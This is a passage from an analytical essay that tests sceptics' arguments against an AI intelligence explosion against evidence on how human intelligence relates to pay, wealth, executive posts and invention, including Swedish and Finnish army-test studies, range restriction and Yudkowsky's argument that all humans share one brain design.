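Chollet has since offered a reason for the third premise that does not depend on surroundings. In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Towell quotes a later post in which Chollet calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". Towell takes this to mean how efficiently a system turns experience into models that work in new situations. Improving it is like making a ball rounder, which yields little once the ball is nearly round. If people are already close to the bound, as Towell takes Chollet to believe, even a perfect machine could not be much more intelligent than they are in this sense. It could still be faster and have a better memory, but Chollet thinks people can get most of those advantages from external tools.

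Yudkowsky rejects the third premise, arguing that all human brains share nearly the same design, so differences between them set no limit on other minds. Grace doubts that people are so alike in what they can do. She puts the gap between the best and worst chess players at about 2,000 Elo points, while guesses at the gap between random moves and amateur play range from 400 to 2,800 points.

The fourth premise connects the earlier ones to an intelligence explosion, which is a matter of capability. An AI system could design better AI systems without owning anything or giving anyone orders, as long as people supplied it with chips and electricity. To defend the premise, a sceptic has to argue either that the AI system would eventually need wealth and power of its own to continue the process, or that the returns to intelligence shrink in AI research as they do in careers.

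### A modest conclusion and a strong one

One could conclude modestly that differences in human intelligence do not support the idea of runaway gains, or more strongly that they are evidence against it.

Suppose you think there is a 50 per cent chance that more intelligence would bring runaway gains. You then learn that the cleverest people are not the richest or most powerful. If you would have given this a 90 per cent probability with or without runaway gains, it should not change your estimate, and only the modest conclusion follows. But if you would have given it 90 per cent without runaway gains and only 60 per cent with them, your estimate should fall from 50 to 40 per cent, so this is weak evidence against runaway gains.

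For wealth and power, the modest conclusion needs only the first premise. To extend it to discovery, a sceptic would also have to show that discoveries stop keeping pace with intelligence, and Aaronson's examples make that harder to believe. Anyone who thinks that differences between humans are no evidence about machines must accept the modest conclusion without needing any of the premises, but must also give up the Turing example.

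The strong conclusion needs all four premises. If clever people simply want other things, or if machines do not follow the human pattern, the fact that professors are not billionaires is weak evidence about what smarter machines could do. Even all four premises would not justify the word "impossibility" in Chollet's title, because a pattern among people can make an outcome less likely without ruling it out. Aaronson found some valuable criticisms in the essay but thought its certainty was as unwarranted as Kurzweil's near-certainty on the other side.

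The fourth premise is the easiest to overlook. Boaz Barak (2017), in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, agreed with Chollet that people who changed history rarely did so through intelligence alone. He mentioned William James Sidis, an American child prodigy who spent his adult life in obscurity. But he also argued that a simulated population of average people would speed up scientific discovery if it were large and fast enough. None of its members would need to become rich or powerful.

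## What studies find about ability, pay, wealth and achievement at the top

The sceptics' first premise is that wealth and power stop rising in step with measured intelligence at high levels. To test this, researchers can sort people by test score and compare their wealth. A widely reported Swedish study from 2023 instead sorted people by income and compared their test scores. That addresses a different question, which can have a different answer. For example, most professional basketball players are under seven feet tall, yet a man of seven feet is far more likely to play professionally than a man of six and a half feet.

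### Pay in Sweden

Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, compared Swedish men's pay with their scores on a compulsory army test taken at 18 or 19. According to the methods passage that Wash Park Prophet (2023) quotes, they started with 670,203 men who entered the labour market between 1991 and 2003. They kept the 59,387 who were born in Sweden, took the test in a year when at least 90 per cent of their age group enlisted, and had eleven years of recorded pay centred on age 40. The pay data came from official registers, which include the very high earners whom surveys usually miss.

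Across most of the pay range, men who earned more had clearly higher test scores. Average ability stopped rising above about €60,000 a year, where it was roughly one standard deviation above the mean, equivalent to an IQ of 115. The top 1 per cent scored slightly lower than the men just below them, although they earned about twice as much, according to Linköping University (2023), the lead author's employer. Ability also levelled off among the most prestigious occupations, though less sharply. Differences in prestige among accountants, doctors, lawyers, professors, judges and members of parliament were unrelated to their test scores.

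Hedrih (2023), in *More intelligent individuals earn more money overall*, quotes the researchers' conclusion that at the top of the wage distribution "cognitive ability ceases to play any role". That goes further than their result, which is that men earning €120,000 score no higher on the ability test, on average, than men earning €60,000. This does not show whether men with an IQ of 140 earn more on average than men with an IQ of 120. Persistent Ruminator's *IQ & Income* makes this objection but warns against exaggerating it. If scores far above 115 raised pay a great deal, more high scorers would be in the top income groups, and the average score there would be higher. The plateau in scores is therefore some evidence that the benefits of ability level off, but it is indirect, because luck and family background also affect who reaches the top.

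The study also can't test Chollet's claim that a man with an IQ of 170 is no more likely to have a great impact than a man with an IQ of 130, because both would get the top score on the army's test. The army reported scores from 1 to 9 in steps of half an SD, and on the standard version of such a scale a 9 covers everyone above about 1.75 SDs, or an IQ of 126. The top 1 per cent of earners is also a small group, of only about 590 men.

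### Pay in Finland and Norway

Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Marko Terviö (2024) studied more than 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway and found that ability rose most steeply with earnings rank at the top, with no plateau. According to their abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top*, the top 1 per cent of earners scored about one standard deviation higher than men with median earnings, who scored about half a standard deviation higher than the bottom 1 per cent. Earnings also rose most steeply with ability among the men with the highest scores.

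Top earners in Sweden, Finland and Norway seem to have similar cognitive ability, about one standard deviation above average. In Sweden, the men who earn slightly less score just as high, but in Finland and Norway they score noticeably lower.

In *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, a preliminary note on the Finnish data, Terviö (2023) divided men into a hundred equal groups by their average earnings between the ages of 35 and 45. Men at the 80th percentile of earnings averaged the 60th percentile of test scores, men at the 90th averaged the 68th, and men in the top group averaged the 80th, so average scores rose faster towards the top. In the top group, 29 per cent had the maximum score of 9. In Sweden, the share with a 9 was flat between the 90th and 97th percentiles of earnings and fell steeply above that.

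When Terviö sorted the same men by ability, their average earnings rank rose almost in a straight line from the 15th to the 90th percentile of scores, and slightly faster above that. The faster rise was clearer when earnings were measured in euros. Between the ages of 35 and 45, men in the top 1 per cent of scores had wages among the top 1 per cent of all Finnish wage earners in only about 11 per cent of years, though that is far more often than an average worker did.

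### Why the countries might differ

The studies have more in common than their results suggest:

| | Sweden | Finland |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 59,387 | about 336,000 with a score and all eleven years of earnings |
| Ages at which they measured earnings | eleven years centred on 40 | 35 to 45 |
| Earnings | wages | wages and income from self-employment |
| Test | four parts, before military service | three parts, in the first weeks of service |
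| Coverage of the test | about 94 per cent of each age group | about 80 per cent of native-born men |
| Score | 1 to 9 | 1 to 9, and a finer continuous score |

Terviö could not explain the disagreement. Below the top tenth of earners the Swedish and Finnish curves look almost the same, so the explanation has to be something that affects only high earners. He considered whether the definition of earnings was responsible, since business owners can often take their income as capital gains instead of wages, but leaving out self-employment income made little difference in Finland. He also wondered whether the Swedes who went on to earn the most were unusually likely to take the army's test carelessly, which would make their scores understate their ability, but he had no evidence that they were.

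The finer Finnish score doesn't explain the difference. Terviö weighted the parts of the test to predict earnings as well as possible, but the army's own nine-point scores gave nearly the same curve. The treatment of very high wages doesn't explain it either, because the Finnish register replaces every wage in the top 1 per cent with the median of that group, which would tend to flatten the curve at the top. This replacement also means that Terviö's results cannot show what happens within the top 1 per cent, where the sceptics' billionaires are.

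*IQ & Income* suggests that the Swedes were at an earlier stage of their careers than the Finns. It finds nearly a plateau in the Swedish results ten years after starting work, but a slow continued rise after twenty. The main Swedish result covers the same ages as the Finnish one, so age alone cannot explain the difference, but experience might. A man who sat the Swedish test in the 1970s was over thirty by 1991, so he could be in the sample only if he entered the labour market late by the researchers' definition. *The effect of early cognitive ability on earnings over the life-cycle* (Falch and Sandgren, 2008) found that, among people with similar education, the extra earnings that go with early ability increase with experience until about 15 to 25 years into a career. If many of the Swedes had shorter careers behind them at 40 than the Finns did, ability would have had less time to affect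 their pay. This fits both results, but does not explain why only the top tenth would differ.

Top pay in Sweden may also have become less related to ability for reasons specific to Sweden. Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg (2018) examined Swedish finance, where wages had risen extraordinarily, and found no improvement in the workers' measured talent, either on average or at the top. They concluded that finance workers were capturing rents, meaning pay above what it would take to attract equally able people. Such rents move workers into the top pay brackets even though they are no cleverer than before. This could explain the difference between countries only if rents affected top pay more in Sweden than in Finland or Norway.

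For the first premise, the Finnish and Norwegian results deserve more weight than the Swedish one, because they cover more than ten times as many men and show directly how earnings change as ability rises. The Swedish researchers were careful about how far to extend their finding, which covers only cognitive skills and only men in Sweden (University of Amsterdam, 2023).

### Wealth

In 2007, the economist Jay Zagorsky studied how IQ relates to income and to wealth, which is what people own minus what they owe. He used a survey that had followed Americans since their teens. Scientific American's *A Wealth of Smarts Does Not Guarantee Actual Wealth* describes his results for 7,403 people who took an army aptitude test in 1980 and answered questions about their finances in 2004, when they were around forty. Each extra IQ point was associated with $202 to $616 more income a year, so someone with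 an IQ of 130 would earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 more a year than someone with an IQ of 100.

Zagorsky found no relationship between IQ and wealth. People with an IQ of 105 had a higher average net worth than those with an IQ of 110, and the chance of having missed a payment rose with IQ. Adjusting for education, job status and smoking did not change the result. He did not know why, but suggested that clever people might take more financial risks or remember their missed payments better.

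Zagorsky's finding goes further than the sceptics need, because he found no benefit to wealth at any level of intelligence. But his sample was far too small to include many extreme cases. If it mirrored the population, about 170 of its members had IQs above 130 and about ten had IQs above 145. We also can't learn much from it about great fortunes, which only a tiny fraction of people have. Its members were around forty, when many people still have decades of saving ahead of them.

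Evidence on the very rich points the other way, though it is much cruder. In Quartz's *We should be paying attention to the 1% of brainiacs, not billionaires*, the psychologist Jonathan Wai estimated how many billionaires belong to the cleverest 1 per cent. He had no test scores for them, so he counted those who had attended universities where the typical student scores in the top 1 per cent. About 45 per cent of American billionaires in 2012 and 2013 had attended one, 45 times the share expected by chance. For billionaires worldwide, he used each country's ten highest-ranked universities and got 34 per cent.

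Wai admits that some of these people inherited their money and that elite universities favour the children of former students. A billionaire's son may have gone to Harvard because his father was rich. The method also estimates only how clever the rich are, not how likely clever people are to become rich. Even if clever people are 45 times as likely as others to become billionaires, nearly all of them never will, and a sample of 7,403 people would not reveal the difference.

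### Running a company

Chief executives are a better test of power than high earners, because they control large organisations. *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2015) matched the army records of 1.3 million Swedish men with a register of company heads, and found about 26,000 who had run a company between 2004 and 2010. The army records contained the men's cognitive scores, height, and a psychologist's rating of traits such as emotional stability, persistence and willingness to take responsibility.

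The average man scored 5.2 out of 9 on the cognitive test. The heads of small companies averaged 6.0, and the heads of companies with more than 10 billion kronor (about $1.2 billion) in assets averaged 7.2. Half of the large-company heads scored below the top 17 per cent of the population. Doctors, whom Barak and Edelman compared with company heads, averaged 7.5. The heads of large companies earned about twelve times as much as the rest of the population. They still earned 9.6 times as much after Adams and colleagues adjusted for ability, personality and height, so these traits explain little of their pay.

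These scores make the bosses look unremarkable. But the same figures can also be turned round to show how a man's chances of becoming a boss depended on his score. Dividing each group's share of the top posts by its share of the population gives its chances relative to those of the average man:

| Cognitive score | Share of all men | Share of large-company heads | Relative chance of the post |
|---|---|---|---|
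| 1–6 | 75% | 31% | 0.4 |
| 7 | 13% | 31% | 2.4 |
| 8 | 8% | 21% | 2.6 |
| 9 | 4% | 17% | 4.3 |

A man with the top score was about ten times as likely to run a large company as a man who scored 6 or below, and the likelihood did not level off as scores rose. But the paper's figures imply only about 145 such executives, so chance may account for some of the difference between neighbouring rows. The psychologist's rating was a better predictor than the cognitive score of who would become a chief executive.

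Adams and colleagues also found that average traits rose steadily with pay among chief executives. This appears to conflict with the Swedish plateau, since the median large-company head earned more than 99.9 per cent of the population. Both findings can be true if chief executives are only a small part of the top 1 per cent.

Very few clever men became powerful in this sense. More than 60,000 men had a better combination of the three traits than the median large-company head. For each large-company head, over a hundred men with better traits worked in lower management and another 25 ran smaller companies. Adams and colleagues doubt that so many men did not want the top job. One obvious reason so few got it is that there were very few such jobs, which would still be true if everyone became cleverer.

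Wai's method put 38.6 per cent of the heads of Fortune 500 companies in the top 1 per cent of ability, while the Swedish tests put only 17 per cent of large-company heads in the top 4 per cent. The gap may be partly because Fortune 500 companies are larger, but it is also a reason to suspect that counting prestigious degrees overstates how clever powerful people are. The same doubt applies to his figures for billionaires.

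### Discovery and invention

Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021) is the broadest test of Chollet's claim that the link between IQ and success breaks down. It used data on 48,558 people in the United States and Britain to check whether the effects of ability on later life weaken at high scores. Clearer Thinking reports that where ability had an effect, the relationship was almost always close to a straight line, and the departures from it were too small to matter in practice. Clearer Thinking also compared people with low, average and high IQs itself, and found mostly negligible differences in how strongly IQ was related to other outcomes.

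A sample of 48,558 would include about 1,100 people with IQs above 130 but only about 65 with IQs above 145. A sample that size is enough to reject the idea that ability stops mattering at 115 or 120. Testing whether it still matters further up requires selecting exceptionally clever people and giving them a test hard enough to tell them apart.

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY), which began in 1971, distinguishes among very able children by giving them the SAT, an American university entrance exam, about five years early. The brightest 12-year-olds would all get nearly full marks on a test designed for their age, but their SAT scores spread out widely. Researchers have followed more than 5,000 participants since. In *Intellectual Precocity*, Lubinski and Benbow (2021) argue that earlier studies found a threshold above which more ability made no difference only because their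 tests were too easy, their samples were too small, or the successes they measured were too common among clever people.

Lubinski and Benbow describe a comparison of more than 2,300 participants, all in the top 1 per cent of ability, divided into quarters by their scores before the age of 13. Over 25 years later, the top quarter had achieved considerably more than the bottom quarter. RIOT IQ's *Is very high intelligence more beneficial than moderately high intelligence* gives the differences as odds ratios, but wrongly describes them as how many times likelier each outcome was. The ratio was 3.56 for earning a doctorate, 3.01 for obtaining a patent and between 4.55 and 4.97 for publishing literary or scholarly work. If a quarter of the bottom group earned doctorates, a ratio of 3.56 would mean that about 54 per cent of the top group did. The ratio for having an income in the top 5 per cent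 was lower, at 2.31, so higher ability within this group was more strongly linked to publishing than to high pay.

Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues (2006), in *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades*, followed 380 people who had scored in the top 0.01 per cent in mathematical or verbal reasoning before they were 13. By their mid-thirties, 52 per cent of the men and 54 per cent of the women had doctorates. In earlier groups from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY), drawn from the top 1 per cent, 28 per cent of the men and 24 per cent of the women had doctorates, compared with about 1 per cent of the general population. The rates were lower in later counts of people in the top 0.01 per cent, at 44 per cent of 320 SMPY participants and 37 per cent of 259 people from a similar programme at Duke University.

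These figures give no sign that the benefits shrink at the top, though the comparison is rough because the groups were born at different times and researchers selected them in slightly different ways. On a normal curve, the average member of the top 1 per cent is about 2.7 SDs above the mean, and the average member of the top 0.01 per cent is about 4 SDs above it. The share with doctorates therefore rises by about nine percentage points per SD between the general population and the top 1 per cent, and by somewhere between eight and twenty points per SD between the top 1 per cent and the top 0.01 per cent.

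Among the 380, 14.5 per cent held at least one patent, compared with about 1 per cent of American adults. Lubinski and colleagues also followed students from the best American graduate programmes in mathematics, engineering and physical science, who had already chosen the careers that produce patents, and 26.6 per cent of them held patents. Incomes above $250,000, however, occurred almost only among the 380. Even among very able people, achievement evidently depends a great deal on what they do with their ability.

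Part of the effect may come from other advantages, since children who enter talent searches tend to have ambitious parents, and a very high score brings attention and opportunities. But Lubinski and Benbow report similar differences after allowing for people's level of education and the quality of their university, and *Improving Gifted Talent Development Can Help Solve Multiple Consequential Real-World Problems* notes that researchers have found the same pattern in random samples of gifted people. A more serious limitation is that a doctorate or a patent is a much smaller achievement than discovering the structure of DNA. SMPY contradicts the idea that ability above an IQ of 130 makes no difference to intellectual achievement, but it cannot show how the chance of a historic discovery changes between 130 and 170.

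Finnish studies of inventors avoid the problem of who enters a talent search, because nearly all young men took the army's test. Terviö reports that about 7 per cent of men with the highest score on its visual puzzles became inventors, against less than 1 per cent of men who scored below the median. The share kept rising up to the highest cognitive scores. Marginal Revolution's *The social origins of inventors* (2017) quotes the economists Aghion, Akcigit, Hyytinen and Toivanen, who compared inventors with doctors and lawyers. IQ accounted for 66 per cent of the variation that their model could explain in who became an inventor, and parents' education for 16 per cent. Parents' education mattered most for who became a doctor or lawyer.

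The 66 per cent depends on what else is in the model. An earlier draft, *Living the American Dream in Finland* (Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, 2016), also included the men's own education, which accounted for 81.7 per cent of the explained variation, while IQ accounted for only 16.8 per cent. Clever people tend to stay in education longer, so a model that includes both attributes some of IQ's effect to education. These percentages also leave out whatever the model could not explain, which may be most of why one man invents something and another does not.

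Opportunity matters as well. According to VoxEU's *The social origins and IQ of inventors*, Finns whose fathers had the highest incomes were about ten times as likely to become inventors as those whose fathers had the lowest. The pattern in the United States is very similar, even though Finland has free universities and much less inequality. Family background presumably keeps some people who are clever enough to invent things from doing so, which is close to Chollet's point about Einstein in the patent office.

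### How the first premise fares

The premise is probably false for pay over the range these studies cover. In Finland and Norway, earnings keep rising with ability, and they rise faster near the top. The Swedish plateau is puzzling, but it is a plateau in the ability of high earners, so it cannot show that extra ability stops raising pay.

The premise has its strongest support in the evidence on wealth. Zagorsky found that intelligence had no benefit for wealth among ordinary Americans, but his study cannot show whether this holds for exceptionally intelligent people. Wai's figures suggest that such people are greatly overrepresented among billionaires, although his method probably exaggerates how much.

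A Swedish man's chance of running a large company kept rising up to the highest ability score the army recorded, with no sign of the levelling off that the premise requires. The sceptics are right, though, that the people in charge are rarely the cleverest, and that the cleverest people rarely hold such positions.

Up to IQs of around 160, the evidence on intellectual achievement is against a general rule that intelligence stops being useful beyond 130. A sceptic can still argue from wealth and from the modest abilities of the people at the top.

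## Why a correlation can fade at the top while ability still matters

The sceptics' second premise is that wealth and power stop rising in proportion to intelligence because additional intelligence brings less and less benefit. The usual evidence is a correlation that weakens or disappears among very able or very successful people. Chollet and several popular writers have relied on this evidence, and *Right-Tail Range Restriction* (Kell and Wai, 2019) collects examples. The journalist Malcolm Gladwell wrote that IQ points beyond about 120 seem to bring no measurable advantage, and the psychologist Anders Ericsson and Robert Pool wrote that IQ has no correlation with productivity among scientists.

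A correlation measures how closely people cluster around a trend line, not how steep the line is. It can fall almost to zero among able people even if each extra point of ability still adds as much to achievement, on average, as it does among people in general.

### A worked example

Suppose that ability and success are both normally distributed, that their correlation is 0.4, and that average success rises with ability in a straight line. If both are measured in standard deviations (SDs), the slope of the line equals the correlation, so each extra SD of ability (15 IQ points) brings 0.4 SDs more success on average. This holds at every level of ability, so returns to ability never diminish in this example. People of equal ability still differ widely in success, with an SD of about 0.92.

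Now take only the top 1 per cent by ability, which means everyone with an IQ above about 135. Most of them are only just above that mark, so the SD of ability within the group is about 0.31 instead of 1. Other influences on success vary as much as ever, so ability accounts for much less of the difference between one person and another. The correlation within the group is

r′ = r u ÷ √(1 − r² + r²u²)

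where r is the correlation in the whole population and u is the SD of ability in the group divided by the SD in the population. With r = 0.4 and u = 0.31, the correlation falls to about 0.13. The share of the variation in success that goes with ability is the square of the correlation, so it drops from 16 per cent to less than 2 per cent. A researcher who tested a hundred such people could easily find no correlation at all. Yet the slope is still 0.4, and someone with an IQ of 150 can expect as large an advantage over someone with an IQ of 135 as that person has over someone with an IQ of 120.

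This fall in the correlation is called range restriction. Dunbar and Linn (1991), in *Range Restriction Adjustments in the Prediction of Military Job Performance*, demonstrated it with 5,000 simulated people whose test scores and job performance correlated at 0.60. When they kept only the half with the higher test scores, the correlation fell to 0.398, but the line relating job performance to test scores stayed the same.

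Range restriction can also make the better of two predictors look worse. In another of Dunbar and Linn's examples, two tests have correlations of 0.50 and 0.45 with performance. If an employer hires only the top 5 per cent on the first test, the correlations among the recruits fall to 0.21 for the first test and 0.30 for the second. Similarly, persistence may seem to matter more than intelligence among professors because universities have already selected them for intelligence.

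The correlation would fade at the top even if returns to ability were constant, so the fading is poor evidence that returns diminish. The formula cannot prove that returns are constant, because it assumes a straight line with the same spread around it everywhere.

### Why the most successful are rarely the most able

In the same example, the top 1 per cent by success average 2.67 SDs above the mean in success but only about 1.07 SDs above it in ability, equivalent to an IQ of 116. This is regression toward the mean, in which people who are extreme in one respect are, on average, less extreme in anything imperfectly correlated with it. Likewise, the top 1 per cent by ability average 2.67 SDs above the mean in ability and about 1.07 in success. The top earners in Sweden, Finland and Norway are about one SD above average in ability, which is roughly what we would expect under constant returns.

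Lewis (2014), in *Why the tails come apart*, explains the pattern with a model in which wealth depends equally on two independent traits, intelligence and conscientiousness. Suppose 10 people are 4 SDs above average in intelligence and 500 are 3 SDs above. The first group is richer on average. But the most conscientious of 10 people will typically be about 1.5 SDs above average in conscientiousness, and the most conscientious of 500 about 3 SDs above. The richest person in the first group therefore has a combined score of about 5.5, and the richest in the second about 6. So the richest person overall probably comes from the larger, slightly less intelligent group, even though more intelligence always helps.

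A commenter on *Why the tails come apart* compared two hypothetical basketball teams, one made up of the best ten players from the 1,000 tallest Americans of playing age and the other of the best ten from the next 100,000 tallest. The commenter estimated that the teams would be about equally good, because having 100 times as many people to choose from would make up for a height disadvantage of about four inches.

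Other readers worked out how rarely the same person comes first on two measures. In one reader's simulations, this happened more than half the time only when the correlation was above about 0.95. Another cited a 1960 proof which implies that, for any correlation short of perfect, the probability falls towards zero as the population grows, if both measures are normally distributed. So in a world of eight billion people, the fact that the cleverest person is not the richest is almost no evidence about the value of intelligence. This result depends on the normal distribution. When a third reader simulated a predictor with far more extreme values, the highest values predicted the best outcomes very well.

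None of this makes ability unimportant to reaching the top. In the worked example, the chance of being among the most successful 1 per cent rises steeply with IQ:

| IQ | Average success, in SDs | Chance of reaching the top 1% by success |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.6% |
| 115 | 0.4 | 1.8% |
| 130 | 0.8 | 4.8% |
| 145 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 160 | 1.6 | 21% |

Someone with an IQ of 160 is nearly forty times as likely to reach that level as someone with an IQ of 100, but about four out of five people with an IQ of 160 do not reach it.

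Lewis also considered the possibility that too much of a quality can be harmful, which is closer to the sceptics' premise. Very tall basketball players may lose agility, and a very high IQ may bring problems too. He guessed that such hidden drawbacks are common. But the players with the fastest serves are not the best tennis players, and the tallest people are not the heaviest, and he thought it would be strange if a hidden drawback explained each of these cases.

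### Studying only the successful

Selecting people by ability lowers the correlation but leaves the slope unchanged, whereas selecting them by success lowers both. Among the top 1 per cent by success in the worked example, the correlation is again about 0.13, but the slope of success on ability falls from 0.4 to about 0.045. The less able members of this group got in only because they had large advantages of other kinds, which hide most of what ability contributed. Kell and Wai note that among professional basketball players, height is almost uncorrelated with performance, and sometimes negatively correlated. Presumably teams hire a short player only if he is exceptionally good in other ways.

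Selecting people by the sum of two qualities can make the correlation between those qualities negative among the people selected. If a university admitted only students with nearly the same total score in mathematics and verbal reasoning, those who were better at mathematics would be worse at verbal reasoning.

A recent dispute concerns this kind of selection. Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) compared world-class performers in fields including science, sport and music with people just below that level, and found that the best had improved more gradually in their early years. They concluded that early and peak performance are negatively correlated at the highest levels. Michel Nivard replied that the two are positively related in the population and that looking only at the elite reverses the relationship (quoted in Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias*, 2025). *Studying the Best Can Mislead*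 reports that selection weakens or reverses such relationships in simulations and in data from chess and athletics. The strength of the effect depends on who remains in the sample and how narrowly researchers define the elite.

Ericsson and Pool's claim has the same weakness, since people become professional scientists partly by succeeding at science. SMPY avoids this problem by selecting people for their ability before they have achieved anything. Kell and Wai report that 2.3 per cent of its members from the top 1 per cent of ability had won a grant from the US National Science Foundation, compared with 3.8 per cent of those from the top 0.5 per cent and 6 per cent of those from the top 0.01 per cent. The top 0.01 per cent group had the highest rate even though its members were about 38 on average, fifteen years younger than the top 1 per cent group.

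### Test ceilings, measurement error and choice of work

Correlations also weaken when tests are too easy, which is how Lubinski and Benbow explained earlier findings of a threshold. According to Kell and Wai, about 1,700 American students in the high-school class of 2017 got perfect marks on the SAT. Because these students all have the same score, their scores can't correlate with their later success.

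Random error in test scores lowers both the correlation and the slope. If a fifth of the variation in scores is random error, people who score 130 have an average true ability of about 124, and success rises a fifth less per point of test score than per point of true ability. Random error in the measure of success, such as an unusually good year's pay, lowers the correlation but doesn't bias the slope.

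Some errors can create the appearance of a threshold. In *Threshold-like associations as a function of disturbance*, Sorjonen, Ingre and Melin (2019) gave 400 simulated people almost unrelated IQ and creativity scores. They then picked a random proportion for each person and reduced both scores by it, as illness or lack of effort might. Most people lost little, but a few lost a lot. The resulting correlation was 0.32 below an IQ of 120 and −0.09 above it. The few large reductions lowered both scores together, which produced a trend at the low end.

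This simulation gives a reason to distrust apparent thresholds, but it isn't evidence that ability matters above 120, because ability had no effect at any level in the simulation. The result also requires the same disturbance to affect both measurements. That is plausible when people take two tests on the same day, but much less plausible when researchers compare a test at age 18 with pay at age 40.

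Gifted people may also choose work that pays less than they could earn elsewhere. The evidence is indirect. Kell and Wai report that 24 per cent of SMPY participants in the top 1 per cent of ability earned doctorates, compared with 44 per cent of those in the top 0.01 per cent. Some doctorates lead to high pay, but many lead to lower-paid jobs at universities.

Suppose that each SD of ability raises pay by 0.4 SDs in every career, and that people with doctorates earn one SD less than they would have earned without them. Between the average member of the top 1 per cent and the average member of the top 0.01 per cent, extra ability would add about 0.52 SDs of pay, and the larger share of people with doctorates would subtract 0.20. The slope between the two groups would then be about 0.25 instead of 0.4. Unlike range restriction, this does flatten the line, but it does so because of what clever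 people want rather than a limit on what their intelligence could earn.

### What these effects cannot explain

In the worked example, average ability keeps rising with success. The top 10 per cent by success average about 0.70 SDs above the mean in ability, and the top 1 per cent average 1.07. Because of regression toward the mean, both groups are less far above average in ability than in success.

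A test ceiling would not make the two groups equal either. With a nine-point score like the Swedish army's, the difference between them shrinks only from 0.36 SDs to about 0.32. Random error in the test scores would shrink every difference in the same proportion, so the relationship would stay a straight line. The plateau that Keuschnigg and colleagues found in Sweden must therefore have another cause.

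Finland fits the example much better. With a correlation of 0.4, men at the 80th percentile of earnings should average the 60th percentile of ability, men at the 90th the 65th, and men in the top 1 per cent the 78th. Terviö's figures were 60, 68 and 80. In the example, average ability rises in a straight line with earnings when both are measured in SDs, yet the percentiles still climb faster towards the top, so much of the steepening in the Finnish percentiles may come from the choice of scale. The link between ability and pay does seem tighter at the top in one respect. Among men in the lower half of the earnings distribution, the middle 50 per cent by ability spanned about 1.5 SDs, compared with only 0.9 SDs in the top 1 per cent. The example implies about 1.2 SDs throughout. A test that was too easy for the most able men could explain part of the narrowing.

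Keuschnigg and colleagues suggested that family background and cumulative advantage, in which early success makes later success more likely, could explain the Swedish plateau. Children of wealthy or well-connected parents may inherit money or get help finding the best-paid jobs. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* describes a model of cumulative advantage by Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu (2012). In the model, simulated people go through repeated trials, and each success raises their chance of succeeding again. The most skilled already succeed nearly every time, so early luck can add little to their total. Moderately skilled people can gain much more from luck, and there are far more of them, so the people with the highest totals are less skilled on average than those with slightly lower totals.

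Luck can produce the same pattern without cumulative advantage if it matters more in some occupations than in others. Suppose that an extra SD of ability adds 0.4 units of success in every job. Nine people in ten have steady jobs, where luck has an SD of 0.7 units, and one in ten has a risky job, where it has an SD of 3. People whose success is 1 unit above average have a mean ability 0.58 SDs above the population mean. At 2 units the figure is 0.84, but at 3 units it is only 0.22, because almost everyone there has a risky job, where a high result is mostly luck. Average ability falls steeply at the top, even though extra ability adds the same amount to success at every level and in every job.

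Repeatedly removing the less successful people can have a similar effect. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) showed that the survivors' average skill can rise at first and later fall, even when skill is unrelated to how much risk people take.

The army scores and pay records don't measure luck, so these models show only what could have caused the plateau. The University of Amsterdam reported, with suitable caution, that luck "probably plays a major role", along with the social environment people are born into.

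American evidence on wealth and politics shows no such plateau, though it relies on Wai's rough method of counting people who attended elite universities. Kell and Wai report that 34 per cent of people worth at least $30 million had attended one, compared with 43 per cent of billionaires. In Congress, the figures were 21 per cent for members of the House of Representatives and 41 per cent for senators. Family background could again account for much of the difference.

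### What a slope can tell us

To judge how much ability matters, we need to know the slope, which is how much more success goes with each extra point of ability. To support the second premise, a sceptic would have to show that the slope falls at high levels of ability, and that neither people's preferences nor the limits of the test account for the fall. Zagorsky's slope for wealth was flat at all levels of ability, so it does not show such a fall.

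The slope also depends on the units used to measure success. If each SD of success multiplies pay by the same factor, a constant slope means each extra IQ point raises typical pay by the same percentage, which is a larger number of euros at higher pay.

Whether a slope among people measures the effect of ability also depends on the study's design. Terviö points out that the Finnish men took their tests years before researchers measured their earnings, so high pay cannot have raised their scores, but other factors could have affected both. Parents who help a child with schoolwork may later help the same child find a job. If half of a slope of 0.4 came from such advantages, making someone one SD more able without changing their background would raise their success by only 0.2 SDs. Researchers can adjust for parents' income and education, but not for every advantage a family gives.

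## Whether differences between people tell us about minds outside the human range

The surveys and army records describe only humans. A sceptic can apply them to machines only if the third premise holds, meaning that the pattern among people continues beyond the human range. Optimists make a similar assumption when they argue from Turing or von Neumann to machines somewhat better than either.

### One brain design

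In the reply to Chollet that MIRI published, Yudkowsky uses biology to argue against the sceptics' version of this assumption. Sexual reproduction shuffles genes in every generation. Suppose a new mental ability needed ten genes, and half the population carried each one. Only one person in 1,024 would have all ten, and that person's children would usually lack the full set. Natural selection could hardly favour these genes for an ability that appeared so rarely. If 99 per cent of people carried each gene, however, about 90 per cent would have all ten. Complex machinery therefore has to evolve one part at a time, with each part becoming nearly universal before other parts come to depend on it.

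If this is right, Einstein's brain cannot have contained much complex machinery that other brains lack. Yudkowsky compares people to cars of the same make and model, with the same engine, slightly different sizes and sometimes a missing part. Einstein's brain also wasn't 100 times larger than average or 10,000 times faster. A machine could differ from us in machinery, size and speed at once, so the greatest human achievements set no upper limit on what other minds could do.

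The argument rules out complex new machinery in a few gifted individuals, but not large differences that come from many small genetic ones. Great Danes and Chihuahuas have the same organs, yet a Great Dane weighs more than twenty times as much. Breeders got far beyond the range of sizes found in wild wolves mainly by accumulating small genetic differences. This strengthens Yudkowsky's conclusion, because it suggests that even a brain of the standard human design could be much more capable than von Neumann's.

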